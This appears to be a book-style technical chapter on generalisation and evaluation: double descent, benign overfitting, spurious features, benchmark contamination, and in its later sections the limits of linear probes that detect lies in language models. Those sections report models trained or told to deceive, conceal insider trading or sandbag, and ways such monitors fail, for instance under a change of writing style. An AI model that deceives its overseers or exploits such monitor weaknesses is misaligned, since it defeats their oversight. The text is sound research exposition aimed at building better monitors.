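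In one clear example, researchers used 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and a network whose first layer was random and fixed. They trained only the last layer, and when several sets of weights fitted the data exactly, they used the set with the smallest sum of squares. When the first layer produced 10,000 features, as many as there were training digits, the classifier was useless on new digits. With more features it improved sharply and became more accurate than the best of the smaller models.

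Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. Suppose we have *n* examples with *p* independent, normally distributed features of variance 1, and labels that contain noise of variance σ². We fit by least squares and again take the smallest weights if several sets fit exactly. The noise then adds, on average, this much to the squared error on a new example:

$$\sigma^2\frac{p}{n-p-1}\quad (p<n-1),\qquad \sigma^2\frac{n}{p-n-1}\quad (p>n+1)$$

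For 100 training examples:

| Features | Added error, in multiples of σ² |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 |

With 100 features, only one set of weights fits all 100 labels exactly. Fitting the labels exactly means fitting their noise, which requires very large weights because some combinations of features barely vary in the sample. With thousands of features, many sets of weights fit the labels, and the smallest of them fits the noise through small adjustments to the weights of many features.

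The table covers only the noise. Choosing the smallest weights also shrinks the real pattern, on average to *n*/*p* of its true size. With 10,000 equally variable features, the noise does almost no harm, but 99% of the pattern is lost too. This example shows why double descent doesn't mean larger models always generalise better, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, argued that the number of weights is the wrong thing to put on the horizontal axis. They proposed the effective model complexity of a whole training procedure *T*, which is the largest number of examples it can fit almost perfectly:

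$$\text{EMC}(T)=\max\{n:\ \text{average training error of } T \text{ on } n \text{ examples}\le\varepsilon\}$$

"Deep Double Descent" defines a training procedure's capacity as the largest number of examples it can fit with an average training error of at most ε, and uses ε = 0.1. It predicts that error on new data peaks when this number is close to the size of the training set. Training for longer raises the number, so the error should also peak at some point during training. For large image networks trained on partly wrong labels, the error fell, rose and fell again as training continued. For a medium-sized network that could barely fit its data, the error only fell and then rose, so the network did best when training stopped early.

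Adding data can move a model onto the peak, because fitting a larger training set takes a larger model. In one experiment, some translation models did worse with 18,000 training examples than with 4,000. The peaks were highest when some labels were wrong, but Nakkiran and colleagues also found one on CIFAR-100, a 100-class version of CIFAR-10, without adding any wrong labels. Their general hypothesis is informal, since they can't predict how wide the region around the peak will be.

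Counting weights also doesn't reliably locate the threshold. Belkin and colleagues expected a network to need about one weight for each combination of example and class, or about a billion for ImageNet. Inception V3 fitted 95.2% of the random labels with only about 24 million. Their rule estimates the weights needed to match every output number exactly, but accuracy only requires the labeled class to get the highest score.

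Practitioners may never see the double descent peak. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size, perhaps because early stopping and other standard methods prevent it. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), researchers have derived the double descent curve rigorously for linear regression and some related models, but they don't yet have a complete theory for neural networks.

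A toy experiment suggests how what a network stores may change as its training set grows. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained a tiny network to compress inputs of 10,000 numerical features, nearly all of them zero, into two numbers and then reconstruct them. With few training examples, the network gave each example its own direction in the two-dimensional space, so the examples formed a regular polygon. With thousands, it stored five of the 10,000 features, arranged as a pentagon, instead of individual examples. The error on new inputs had a bump between these two regimes, although the data contained no wrong labels. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, repeated the experiment and found the same regimes, but the changes came at different dataset sizes for reasons nobody identified. Jermyn also found that the network began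 to store general features once each feature had occurred about ten times. Henighan and colleagues don't know whether larger networks work this way.

### When fitting noise does little harm

*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) works out when the smallest weights that fit noisy labels exactly also predict almost as well as the best linear rule. The paper calls this benign overfitting, but "benign interpolation" may be a better name, since accuracy hardly suffers and so it isn't overfitting in the usual sense.

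It requires a few features that vary a lot and a great many that vary very little. For example, a dataset might have 1,000 training examples, with ten strong features of variance 1 and 100,000 weak ones of variance 0.0001. The labels depend on the strong features and on noise with standard deviation σ.

We can raise the prediction for one training example by changing the weak weights in proportion to that example's weak values. The squares of those values add up to about 100,000 × 0.0001 = 10. Their products with another example's weak values mostly cancel, adding up to about 0.03. Raising one example's prediction by 1 therefore changes another's by only about 0.003. Fitting the noise in all 1,000 labels takes 1,000 such changes, each about σ in size and random in sign. Together they shift a new prediction by about √1000 × 0.003σ ≈ 0.1σ, which adds about 0.01σ² to the squared error.

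The strong features keep nearly the right weights. When the model uses the weak features to fit the data exactly, the strong features get almost the same weights as they would in a regression on them alone with a mild penalty on large weights. In this example, the penalty shrinks the weights by about 1%. Estimating ten weights from 1,000 noisy labels adds roughly another 10σ²/1,000 = 0.01σ² to the expected squared error.

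Real features are correlated, so Bartlett and colleagues describe the data by uncorrelated directions, sorted by their variances λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … They define two effective ranks for the directions that remain after the first *k*:

$$r_k=\frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i}{\lambda_{k+1}},\qquad R_k=\frac{\left(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}$$

If the remaining variances are all equal, both ranks are simply the number of remaining directions. If a few directions dominate, both are much smaller. Let *k*\* be the smallest *k* for which *r_k* is at least a constant multiple of *n*. Bartlett and colleagues prove that, unless *k*\* is a sizeable fraction of *n*, the noise adds an error of

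$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n}+\frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right)$$

up to constant factors. In the example, *k*\* is 10 and *R*₁₀ is 100,000, which gives the same two contributions of 0.01σ². A separate condition protects the real pattern. The total variance divided by the largest variance, *r*₀, must be small compared with *n*. Here it is 20 against 1,000. With 10,000 equally variable features and 100 examples it would be 10,000 against 100, and the pattern would vanish, as it did in the regression above.

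Overfitting stops being benign if there are too few weak directions to spread the noise over, or if their variances fall too quickly. For example, if the *k*-th variance is 1/*k*², then *r_k* is only about *k*, so *k*\* is at least of the order of *n*, and the added error never drops below a constant share of σ², however much data we collect. With infinitely many directions, benign overfitting requires variances that fall just barely fast enough for their sum to be finite. It is much easier to get when the number of directions is finite but far larger than *n*.

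Bartlett and colleagues note that their theorem's independence assumptions fail even for extremely wide neural networks, which behave almost like linear models. According to *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026), nearly all later results on benign overfitting in neural networks need many more features than examples. That paper studies the harm that exact fitting does when the number of features is fixed. The definition of "smallest" also matters. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) reports that minimising the sum of the absolute weights, instead of the sum of their squares, can give a very different result for normally distributed data than for other data.

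Classifiers can overfit benignly too, as Chatterji and Long's simulations with 5% wrong labels showed. When they do, their error on new data approaches the share of wrong labels, which is the lowest error any classifier can reach if the new labels are wrong equally often. *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* (2025) points out that earlier proofs covered only special kinds of data, and that the strong-signal case was the least understood, although it looks the easiest. Kondo (2025), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term*, proves that benign overfitting still occurs when the classifier has an adjustable offset, as most do in practice, but under extra conditions on the features. These conditions are strictest when some labels are wrong, and the offset can raise the number of features needed.

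### The hidden penalty and spurious features

The theory so far assumes that new examples come from the same source as the training data. A model that fits noise harmlessly may still depend on a spurious feature, and the mild penalty that makes the fit harmless can even cause that dependence.

Suppose a model has one core and one spurious feature, both with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the label equals the core feature. Without a penalty, regression on plenty of data gives them weights of 1 and 0. If we add 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights to the average squared error, the best weights are about 0.73 and 0.23, because splitting the weight between two correlated features reduces the penalty. The average squared error is 0.015 on new data from the same source, but rises to 0.126 if the features become uncorrelated.

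Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, study models whose inputs consist of many numbers. They measure how much a model depends on the spurious part of an input by replacing the core part with one from an unrelated example, such as replacing the boat in a photograph with a truck while keeping the blue background. If the model's output still matches the original label, "boat", only the background can be responsible.

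In linear regression with more examples than features and no penalty, the model's dependence on the spurious feature is zero on average. A moderate penalty lowers the error on new data from the same source, because the model fits less noise, but it also increases this dependence. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, with enough data and a simplifying assumption about the core features, the penalty with the lowest error is in the range where a larger penalty still increases the dependence. A builder who chooses the penalty on a random held-out split will therefore choose a model that uses the spurious feature.

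Removing the penalty doesn't help a model with far more weights than examples. Bombari and Mondelli show that a network with a random first layer, like the one in the MNIST experiment, makes almost the same predictions as linear regression with a penalty, even when the network has no explicit penalty. This hidden penalty depends on the non-linear step between the layers. In a simulation, a standard step gave a penalty of about 0.05 and the model learned the spurious correlation, while a nearly linear step gave about 0.005 and the model learned hardly any of it. A two-layer network trained on coloured digits and on photographs of boats and trucks also used the spurious feature with little or no explicit penalty.

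*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that a strong and frequent spurious feature dominates early training in very wide networks, much as Puli and colleagues found for linear classifiers. *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression* (2025) studies data in which one direction varies far more than the rest. The harm from fitting noise can then vanish, settle at a fixed level or grow without limit, depending on how strong that direction is, how closely the label follows it and whether the data change between training and use.

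Held-out accuracy remains valid for large neural networks because its margin of error doesn't depend on the number of weights or the training score. It still estimates accuracy only on new examples from the same source as the held-out data.

### Contamination

CIFAR-10 came with test photographs that nobody had trained on. Such examples are much harder to find for a language model, because developers train it on a large part of the public web, which includes most benchmarks, often with their answers. The presence of test questions or answers in the training text is called contamination.

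Duplicates in an ordinary table have a similar effect, but a language model may read a question and still not remember the answer. Suppose a model gets a share *a* of new questions right and a larger share *b* of those it has seen. If it has seen a share *c* of the test, then

$$\text{measured accuracy}=a+c\,(b-a)$$

Suppose a model saw 30% of the test questions in training, and it answers 90% of those correctly but only 60% of the rest. It scores 69%, nine points too high. A stronger model that gets 99% of the seen questions and 95% of the rest right gains only 1.2 points from the same exposure. A small gain therefore doesn't prove that a model hasn't seen the test.

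The most direct check is to search the training text for long runs of words from the test. The search requires access to the training text, which many companies don't even describe, and it misses paraphrases and translations.

Another check needs only the probabilities that the model assigns to text. If the order of the questions in a benchmark is arbitrary, a model that wasn't trained on the file should have no tendency to assign the published order a higher probability than other orders. When a researcher compares the published order with 99 random shuffles, it has only a 1% chance of ranking as the most probable by luck. But a model could easily have learned the answers from scattered web pages that don't list the questions in that order, and this check would not detect that.

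Researchers can also write a new test that resembles the old one. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Hugh Zhang and colleagues (2024) commissioned GSM1k, more than 1,000 school arithmetic problems matched in style and difficulty to GSM8k, a popular public benchmark. Some models scored up to about eight points lower on the new problems, and several model families did worse on them at almost every size. Models that gave higher probability to the text of GSM8k problems tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorised the GSM8k problems.

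The strongest models at the time showed little or no gap, but they also had less to gain from memorising, as the formula shows. All the models could solve many of the new problems. Each test had only a little over 1,000 problems, so a gap of up to about three points for a single model could easily be chance, and the pattern across model families is better evidence than most individual gaps. The comparison also depends on the two tests being equally hard. The new ImageNet photographs turned out to be harder than intended, and a slightly harder GSM1k would also have produced a gap that looked like contamination.

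### Seen problems and faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems from public software projects. A model must change a project's code so that automatic tests pass. The original fixes are public, so a model may have trained on them.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified and said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. *SWE-bench Verified* (Epoch AI, 2026) and *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* (The Decoder) describe two flaws in the benchmark. Leading models had seen some of its problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve, and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

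Contamination raises scores and faulty tests lower them, but the two errors don't cancel out. Faulty tests affect at least 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that writes its own correct solution may fail such a test, while one that has memorized the original fix can pass it. Near the top of the scale, a higher score could therefore reflect more memorization. The 59.4% rate of faulty tests doesn't apply to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI chose the 138 for being hard to solve, and faulty tests make problems harder.

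A new set of problems would have removed the contamination but could have had just as many faulty tests. Somebody has to check the problems as well as keep them out of the training data.

### Private, new and altered questions

The organisers of a private test set publish scores but not questions, which keeps the questions off the web. But if the model runs on its developer's computers, the first test sends every question there, so the organisers must trust the developer not to train on them. Repeated submissions also reveal information through the scores, as with any reused test set. Faulty questions are harder to find too, because outsiders can't inspect them.

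Another way to avoid contamination is to record when each question first appeared and test a model only on questions written after its training text was collected. The same question can't be relied on for later models, because they may have trained on it. Developers also sometimes continue training a model after the cutoff date they announce. If a model does worse on recent questions, the old ones may be contaminated, or the recent ones may be harder. Testing an older model that could have seen neither group helps to separate these explanations.

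An easier approach is to alter existing questions by changing the names, numbers or wording. A model that has memorised an answer will often get the altered question wrong. A computer can also generate an unlimited number of new questions from templates. Both methods keep the structure of the questions, which a model can also learn.

In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) found this problem in CLadder, a 2023 program that generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Its creators had replaced the nouns with nonsense words and seen almost no change in the models' scores, so the models weren't relying on familiar subjects. But many questions give the probability of an outcome with and without a treatment, then ask whether the treatment makes the outcome more likely. Comparing the two numbers almost always gives the right answer, so a model can answer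 correctly without checking whether something else influences both the treatment and the outcome, as proper causal reasoning would require.

Clarke and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions and trained a random forest on superficial features of the text. Its cross-validated accuracy was 87%, about the same as that of current language models. Cross-validation couldn't reveal the shortcut because every fold came from the same generator. Clarke and colleagues also tested four open language models that had probably never seen CLadder. Their accuracy started between 52% and 64%, but all four exceeded 80% after training on 2,000 questions and 94% after 16,000.

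In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues deleted the background conditions and the description of which variables affect which. Without these, formal causal reasoning can't determine the answer, yet five leading models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 points.

Clarke and colleagues conclude that the leading models most likely learned the shortcuts from copies of CLadder data in their training text. But the researchers can't inspect that text, and a capable model might compare the two numbers without having seen CLadder. The deletion experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that a high score on CLadder is poor evidence of causal reasoning in either case.

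They also report that models with high scores on CLadder do no better than chance on CounterBench, a newer causal reasoning benchmark with similar questions. As with training a fake-news classifier on one dataset and testing it on another, the scores might be lower simply because the second dataset is harder. Training a model on part of CounterBench and testing it on the rest wouldn't resolve this, because the model could learn shortcuts specific to CounterBench's question generator instead.

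## Classifiers built on language models

In tests such as CLadder, the language model answers the questions itself. Developers also use language models to build classifiers, for example to recognise spam, dangerous requests or lies in a model's answers. They can fine-tune the model or train a probe on it.

### Fine-tuning and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token.

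Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples. To build a spam classifier, a developer can show the model an email, ask whether it belongs to category X or Y, and change its weights by gradient descent until it usually gives the correct letter.

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that takes a language model's activations as its features. The developer runs the unchanged model on each example, records the activations at one layer, and trains the probe to predict the label from them. Some probes use only the last token's activations, and others use the average over all tokens. Training a probe takes much less computing time than fine-tuning.

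Cover's theorem applies to a probe as it does to any linear classifier, and a probe usually has thousands of inputs and few training examples. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained lie-detecting probes on four sizes of Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, with 1,200 training examples per probe. The smallest model has 1,152 activations per token and the largest has 5,376. Even with 1,152 inputs, a linear classifier can separate half of all labellings of 2,306 examples and almost every labelling of 1,200. Any of these probes could therefore have fitted the training labels perfectly even if the labels had been assigned at random.

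A penalty on large weights reduces the risk of overfitting, and testing on held-out examples shows whether it has happened. The probes' AUC was at least 0.998 on 400 held-out examples, so they had not merely memorised the training set. Builders must also choose which layer to probe (the largest Gemma 3 model has 62), and they need separate validation data to make that choice.

A random split is enough to detect these problems, but most known failures of probes come from spurious features that match the label throughout the collection.

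### Which of two features a classifier learns

In 2026 a group of researchers studied what a classifier learns when two features match the training labels equally well. In one test they used Spanish passages containing computer code and English passages of ordinary prose:

| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| **Spanish** | Training, class X | Held out |
| **English** | Held out | Training, class Y |

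A classifier could separate the training passages by language or by the presence of code. Either rule would get a perfect score on a random split of those passages, but the two rules assign opposite labels in the two held-out cells. The fine-tuned classifier put the held-out Spanish prose in class X and the held-out English code in class Y, so it had learned to classify by language.

The researchers repeated this with 37 features, including tone, lying and the use of capital letters. These make 666 pairs, and the researchers could build 663 of them. They tested each of those pairs with the correlation in both directions, for example Spanish code against English prose and then English code against Spanish prose. This gave 1,326 contests, all on a small open model called Qwen3-1.7B. Other language models wrote the passages and checked that each had the intended features.

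For each contest, the researchers measured how strongly the classifier preferred one feature over the other in the held-out cells. Suppose it gives Spanish prose a log-odds of 6 in favour of the Spanish class, and English code a log-odds of 4 in favour of the English class. Its average preference for language over code is 5, or odds of about 150 to 1. They then gave each feature *A* a strength *s_A*, chosen so that for every pair

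$$\text{preference for } A \text{ over } B\approx s_A-s_B$$

Chess ratings work similarly, with one number per player and predictions based on the difference. The researchers left out one pair at a time, fitted the strengths to the remaining pairs, and predicted which feature would win in the left-out pair. The predictions were right for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. Both features in a left-out pair also appeared in many other pairs, so this test doesn't show how well anyone could predict the strength of a new feature.

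For probes, a short calculation explains why one number per feature works so well. Suppose Spanish shifts the average activations by a vector **a** and English by −**a**, while code shifts them by **b** and prose by −**b**. The two training classes then differ in the direction **a** + **b**, and a linear probe with a strong penalty on its weights points roughly that way. Relative to the midpoint between the classes, Spanish prose lies at **a** − **b**, so its score is

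$$(\mathbf a+\mathbf b)\cdot(\mathbf a-\mathbf b)=|\mathbf a|^2-|\mathbf b|^2$$

The classifier therefore relies more on the feature that shifts the activations more. Similarly, the linear classifier of Puli and colleagues relied more on a spurious feature whose values were ten times as large as those of the other feature. For fine-tuned classifiers, the size of the shift was a weaker predictor of which feature the classifier would rely on. For instance, a single random string inserted in a passage influenced the classifier more than its effect on the activations would suggest.

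Language and leetspeak (replacing some letters with digits) were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy (going along with a user's false claim) and references to being an AI were among the weakest. If the lies in a training set also differ from the honest answers in language or tone, a lie detector will probably learn that difference instead. Exaggerating the weaker feature helped little. Making it as extreme as possible, for example by making every sentence a blatant lie, shifted the average preference by 3.7 with fine-tuning and 0.22 with probes, and changed the winner in only one of the 663 probe contests.

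Telling the model which feature to use was more effective, but only with fine-tuning. Instructing it to classify passages only by how many figures they contain usually moved the fine-tuned classifier towards that feature. The same instruction barely changed the probes, even though the model read it before the passage. The instruction seems to change the model's answer, but not much about how it represents the text. With a 27-billion-parameter model, naming lying as the feature also worked.

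Examples that break the correlation helped both kinds of classifier, and their number mattered more than their share of the training data. Adding one whole held-out cell, labelled by the weaker feature, to the training set gave the right result in the remaining cell for 69% of feature pairs. It usually failed when the two features differed in strength by more than about 12.7, mostly with features such as lying.

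The researchers designed the experiments, but an AI system carried out most of them, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. They thought at least one conclusion was probably wrong, but that the overall picture had about an 80% chance of being right. They worried most about the generated passages, which they had only spot-checked. The strengths also depend on the method, since the rankings for probes and fine-tuned classifiers agreed only moderately.

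### What a lie detector learns from instructions to lie

A probe that detects lies could help developers monitor a language model without checking every answer. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes by telling a model to be honest in some examples and dishonest in others. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) cites an AUC of 0.96 to 0.999 for these probes on forms of strategic deception that were not in the training data.

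When a probe is trained on examples in which the model was told to lie, it is unclear whether the probe detects the lie or the instruction. Kumar used similar instructions, and the model still answered correctly in 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples. The probes did equally well whether the model had lied or answered correctly. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the AUC was 0.998 for lies and 0.999 for correct answers. The probes were therefore detecting something about the instruction, or perhaps an intention to deceive, rather than whether the answer was false.

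### When truth and the expected answer coincide

Jayabahu studied a game in which the training examples can't distinguish truth from another feature at all. The prompt tells a language model a secret value, 0 or 1, and a user asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite value:

| User | Secret value | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
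| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose we train a probe to detect the secret value, using only conversations with allies. In these conversations the secret value always equals the expected answer, so labelling the examples by the expected answer would produce exactly the same probe. We can't determine from held-out conversations with allies which of the two the probe detects. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. The weather in the tank story was aliased with the label in the same way.

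Conversations with rivals do separate the two, because there the expected answer is always the opposite of the secret value. Swapping the labels turns every positive example into a negative one, so on these conversations

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{secret value}}+\text{AUC}_{\text{expected answer}}=1$$

Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards for telling allies the truth about a secret value and lying about it to rivals, until it lied to every rival. The model answered with a letter, and the code linking letters to values changed each time, so a probe could not succeed by detecting the letter. At the last layer, a probe trained on conversations with allies had an average AUC of 0.006 for the secret value in conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUC of 1.000.

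The second probe found the secret value in the same activations, so the first probe's AUC of 0.006 doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth. An AUC of 0.006 for the secret value is also an AUC of 0.994 for the expected answer, which means the first probe had in effect learned to detect the expected answer.

Jayabahu also found two probes that performed equally well on held-out conversations with allies but very differently on conversations with rivals. The experiment used another model, Llama 3.1 8B, with differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. For one wording, a new probe and an older one trained on a different wording both labelled every held-out ally conversation correctly. On conversations with rivals, the new probe had an AUC of 0.080 and the older one 0.986.

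Aliasing doesn't always make a probe learn the wrong feature. Two of the reward-trained models gave rivals the same answer whatever the secret value was, and for those two models the probes trained only on allies had AUCs of 0.815 and 0.969. We can't tell in advance which feature a probe will learn from aliased training data.

The probe trained on both kinds of conversation also had about twice as many examples, so separating the labels may not explain all of its advantage. It needed labelled lies, which a developer may not have for a model that nobody has yet caught lying. The probe's success also did not show that the model was using the information the probe found. Adding the probe's direction to the reward-trained Gemma's activations, at the strengths tested, made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful.

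The probe may also have been detecting a copy of the value stated in the prompt. Jayabahu tested this by making the model work out the value from a comparison of two numbers. On a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, the probe performed at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, whereas it could detect a stated value by layer 4. This is evidence against simple copying, but none of the models that had to work out the value reliably lied to rivals.

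### Lie detectors and false personas

People can ask a language model to play a character who believes false things, such as a flat-earther. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues used such characters to test eight earlier probes and an adapted version of one of them. They collected 8,916 answers from three models playing 15 such characters or acting as an ordinary assistant. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an assistant, even if the character would believe it.

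In the original conversations, every true answer follows the assistant's prompt and every false answer follows a character's prompt. A probe could therefore get a perfect score by recognising the prompt. To prevent this, the researchers placed both answers after the character's prompt. These are the AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training data for the probe | Original prompts | Same prompt for both answers | Wrong answer follows the instructions |
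|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Statements after instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
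| True and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "no" to a question about being helpful | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" and "no" to a question about being deceptive | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The last column shows whether a probe responds to instruction-following rather than truth. For example, a prompt might ask the model to add 7 and 6 and put the result in square brackets. The correct answer is then given in round brackets, which breaks the instruction, and a wrong answer is given in square brackets. All but one of the earlier probes usually ranked wrong answers that followed the instruction above correct answers that didn't. The exception was the probe based on a question about being deceptive, which did worse than chance on the original prompts.

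A second test separated truth from the probability the model assigns to an answer, and a third separated truth from what a character privately believes. Every earlier probe scored below chance on at least one of the three tests.

The new probe is similar to the one trained on statements as chat replies, but its training data also include questions that the model was instructed to answer incorrectly, so truth and obedience conflict in part of the training set. As von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge, this makes the perfect score in the last column unsurprising. The 0.976 on characters is better evidence because the training data contained none of these characters.

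The three special tests don't cover every possible spurious feature. On Gemma 4 31B, the probe based on "Did you lie?" was almost perfect on all three, but its AUC was only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt, so another spurious feature must have affected its scores.

### Writing styles and other kinds of lies

Asking a model to write like a pirate was enough to defeat many of Kumar's probes. Kumar trained them on plainly written answers and tested them on honest and deceptive answers in eight other styles, such as poetic, sarcastic and formal academic:

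| Gemma 3 model | AUC on plain answers | Average AUC across eight styles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 1.000 | 0.652 |
| 4 billion | 1.000 | 0.759 |
| 12 billion | 1.000 | 0.609 |
| 27 billion | 0.993 | 0.485 |

Kumar suggests that the largest model did worst because it followed the style instructions most faithfully, which changed the features that the probe relied on. New probes for two of the models, trained on plain answers and four of the styles, did much better. Their average AUC on the other four styles was 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the 27-billion-parameter model.

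Varied training data account for only part of this improvement. In the second experiment, Kumar also trained the larger model's probes on a different layer, where a probe trained only on plain answers already had an average AUC of 0.921 on the same four styles. Adding other styles raised that average by 0.06, so most of the rise from 0.485 must have come from the change of layer and other differences between the experiments. For the 4-billion-parameter model, adding styles also raised the average by 0.06.

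Kumar's probes also transferred badly between kinds of deception. With the 27-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on instructed lies had an AUC of 1.000 on other instructed lies, but 0.147 on MASK, a benchmark in which a model's statements contradict its estimated beliefs. A probe trained on MASK had an AUC of 0.402 on instructed lies.

### Restricting probes to fewer directions

If a probe can use too many features, developers can restrict it to combinations that are more likely to work on other data. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried this with principal components, which are uncorrelated directions in the activations, ordered by how much the examples vary along each one.

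They trained probes for Llama 3.1 8B on role-playing scenarios and tested them on three other datasets. In two of these, the model conceals insider trading, either in a report or when someone asks about it directly. The third contains cases of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly. Yoo and Skapars kept the first 100 components of the role-play data and compared several ways of choosing among them:

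| Inputs to the probe | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components that a language model chose | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen with labels from the test dataset | 0.929 | 0.832 |

For the second row, a language model read the role-play examples with the highest and lowest values on each component, described the difference, and judged whether it would apply to other kinds of deception. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components that got the highest score twice. Choosing the components that an ordinary probe relied on most worked no better than using all the activations.

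The third row is an upper limit because Yoo and Skapars chose the components using labelled examples from the new dataset, which a developer facing an unknown kind of deception would not have. They measured the AUC on other examples from that dataset, so the score is not simply the result of memorisation. Probes trained on the role-play data already had an AUC of 0.874 when someone asked directly about insider trading, so there was little room for improvement on that dataset.

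In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) chose the directions before looking at any deception dataset. They asked a model to play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact-checker. They averaged the activations for each character, found the main directions in which the characters differed, and trained probes on each example's position along the first three. Such a probe has little capacity to memorise its training data, because by Cover's count a linear classifier with three inputs can fit only half of all possible labellings of eight examples.

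They did the same for sycophancy and tested the method on ten datasets. Performance improved in most cases where the training and test data came from different datasets, but sometimes fell when they came from the same one. Some of the scores are very imprecise because the test sets contained only 22 to 201 examples.

### When the language model has learned the correlation

Removing spurious features from a probe's training data doesn't help if the language model itself has learned them. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people with attributes such as a birthplace and an employer, and trained small language models on texts describing half of them. A person's surname determined an attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise the researchers chose it at random.

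They then tested linear probes and other methods for detecting when the models were making up an answer. Some worked well at ρ = 0, but most failed at ρ = 0.9. When a surname usually indicates the birthplace, a model can confidently name the birthplace of someone it has never read about, so its activations may show little sign that it is guessing.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in existing models. They roughly measured how closely the things named in the question were associated with those in the model's answer by how much the Wikipedia articles about them overlapped. For two open models, detection got worse as the overlap increased, and on the 20% of questions with the most overlap, most methods were barely better than chance.

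### What the tests of lie detectors leave out

The five studies of lie detectors each tested probes on examples that differed from the training data in some way, but other conditions stayed the same:

| Work | Not in the training data | Unchanged between training and test |
|---|---|---|
| Jayabahu | Conversations with rivals | A game with one-letter or one-digit answers |
| von Klinski and colleagues | Characters with false beliefs | Short conversations with one question |
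| Kumar | Four writing styles | Prompts that tell the model to lie |
| Yoo and Skapars | Three datasets of deception | The model, and the earlier project that supplied all four datasets |
| Mahadik and Skapars | All datasets except the one used for training | The model, and in some cases the collection that supplied both datasets |

A developer would most like to catch lies that nobody asked the model to tell. The insider-trading tests come closest to this, because the model conceals its misconduct under pressure without being directly told to deceive. Kumar planned a dataset of sandbagging but dropped it because the models rarely followed instructions to perform badly.

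### Models trained to act

Spurious features can also affect models that choose actions. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, and training makes it more likely to take actions that lead to reward. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced a video game called CoinRun to measure whether agents could complete levels they had never seen. The agent starts at the left, avoids obstacles and gets a reward for reaching a coin at the far right.

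Testing on new levels, like testing on a random split, exposed agents that had memorised particular levels but not those that had learned to run to the right, because the coin was always at the right-hand end. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore trained agents on the usual levels and then moved the coin. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

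Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent gets little reward in a new environment because it competently pursues a different goal. An agent that falls into a game's first pit has instead lost its ability to play.

Agents can collect a moved coin by accident, so the number of coins they collect is hard to interpret on its own. *CoinRun* (2023), which repeated the experiment, reports that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. This small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding obstacles.

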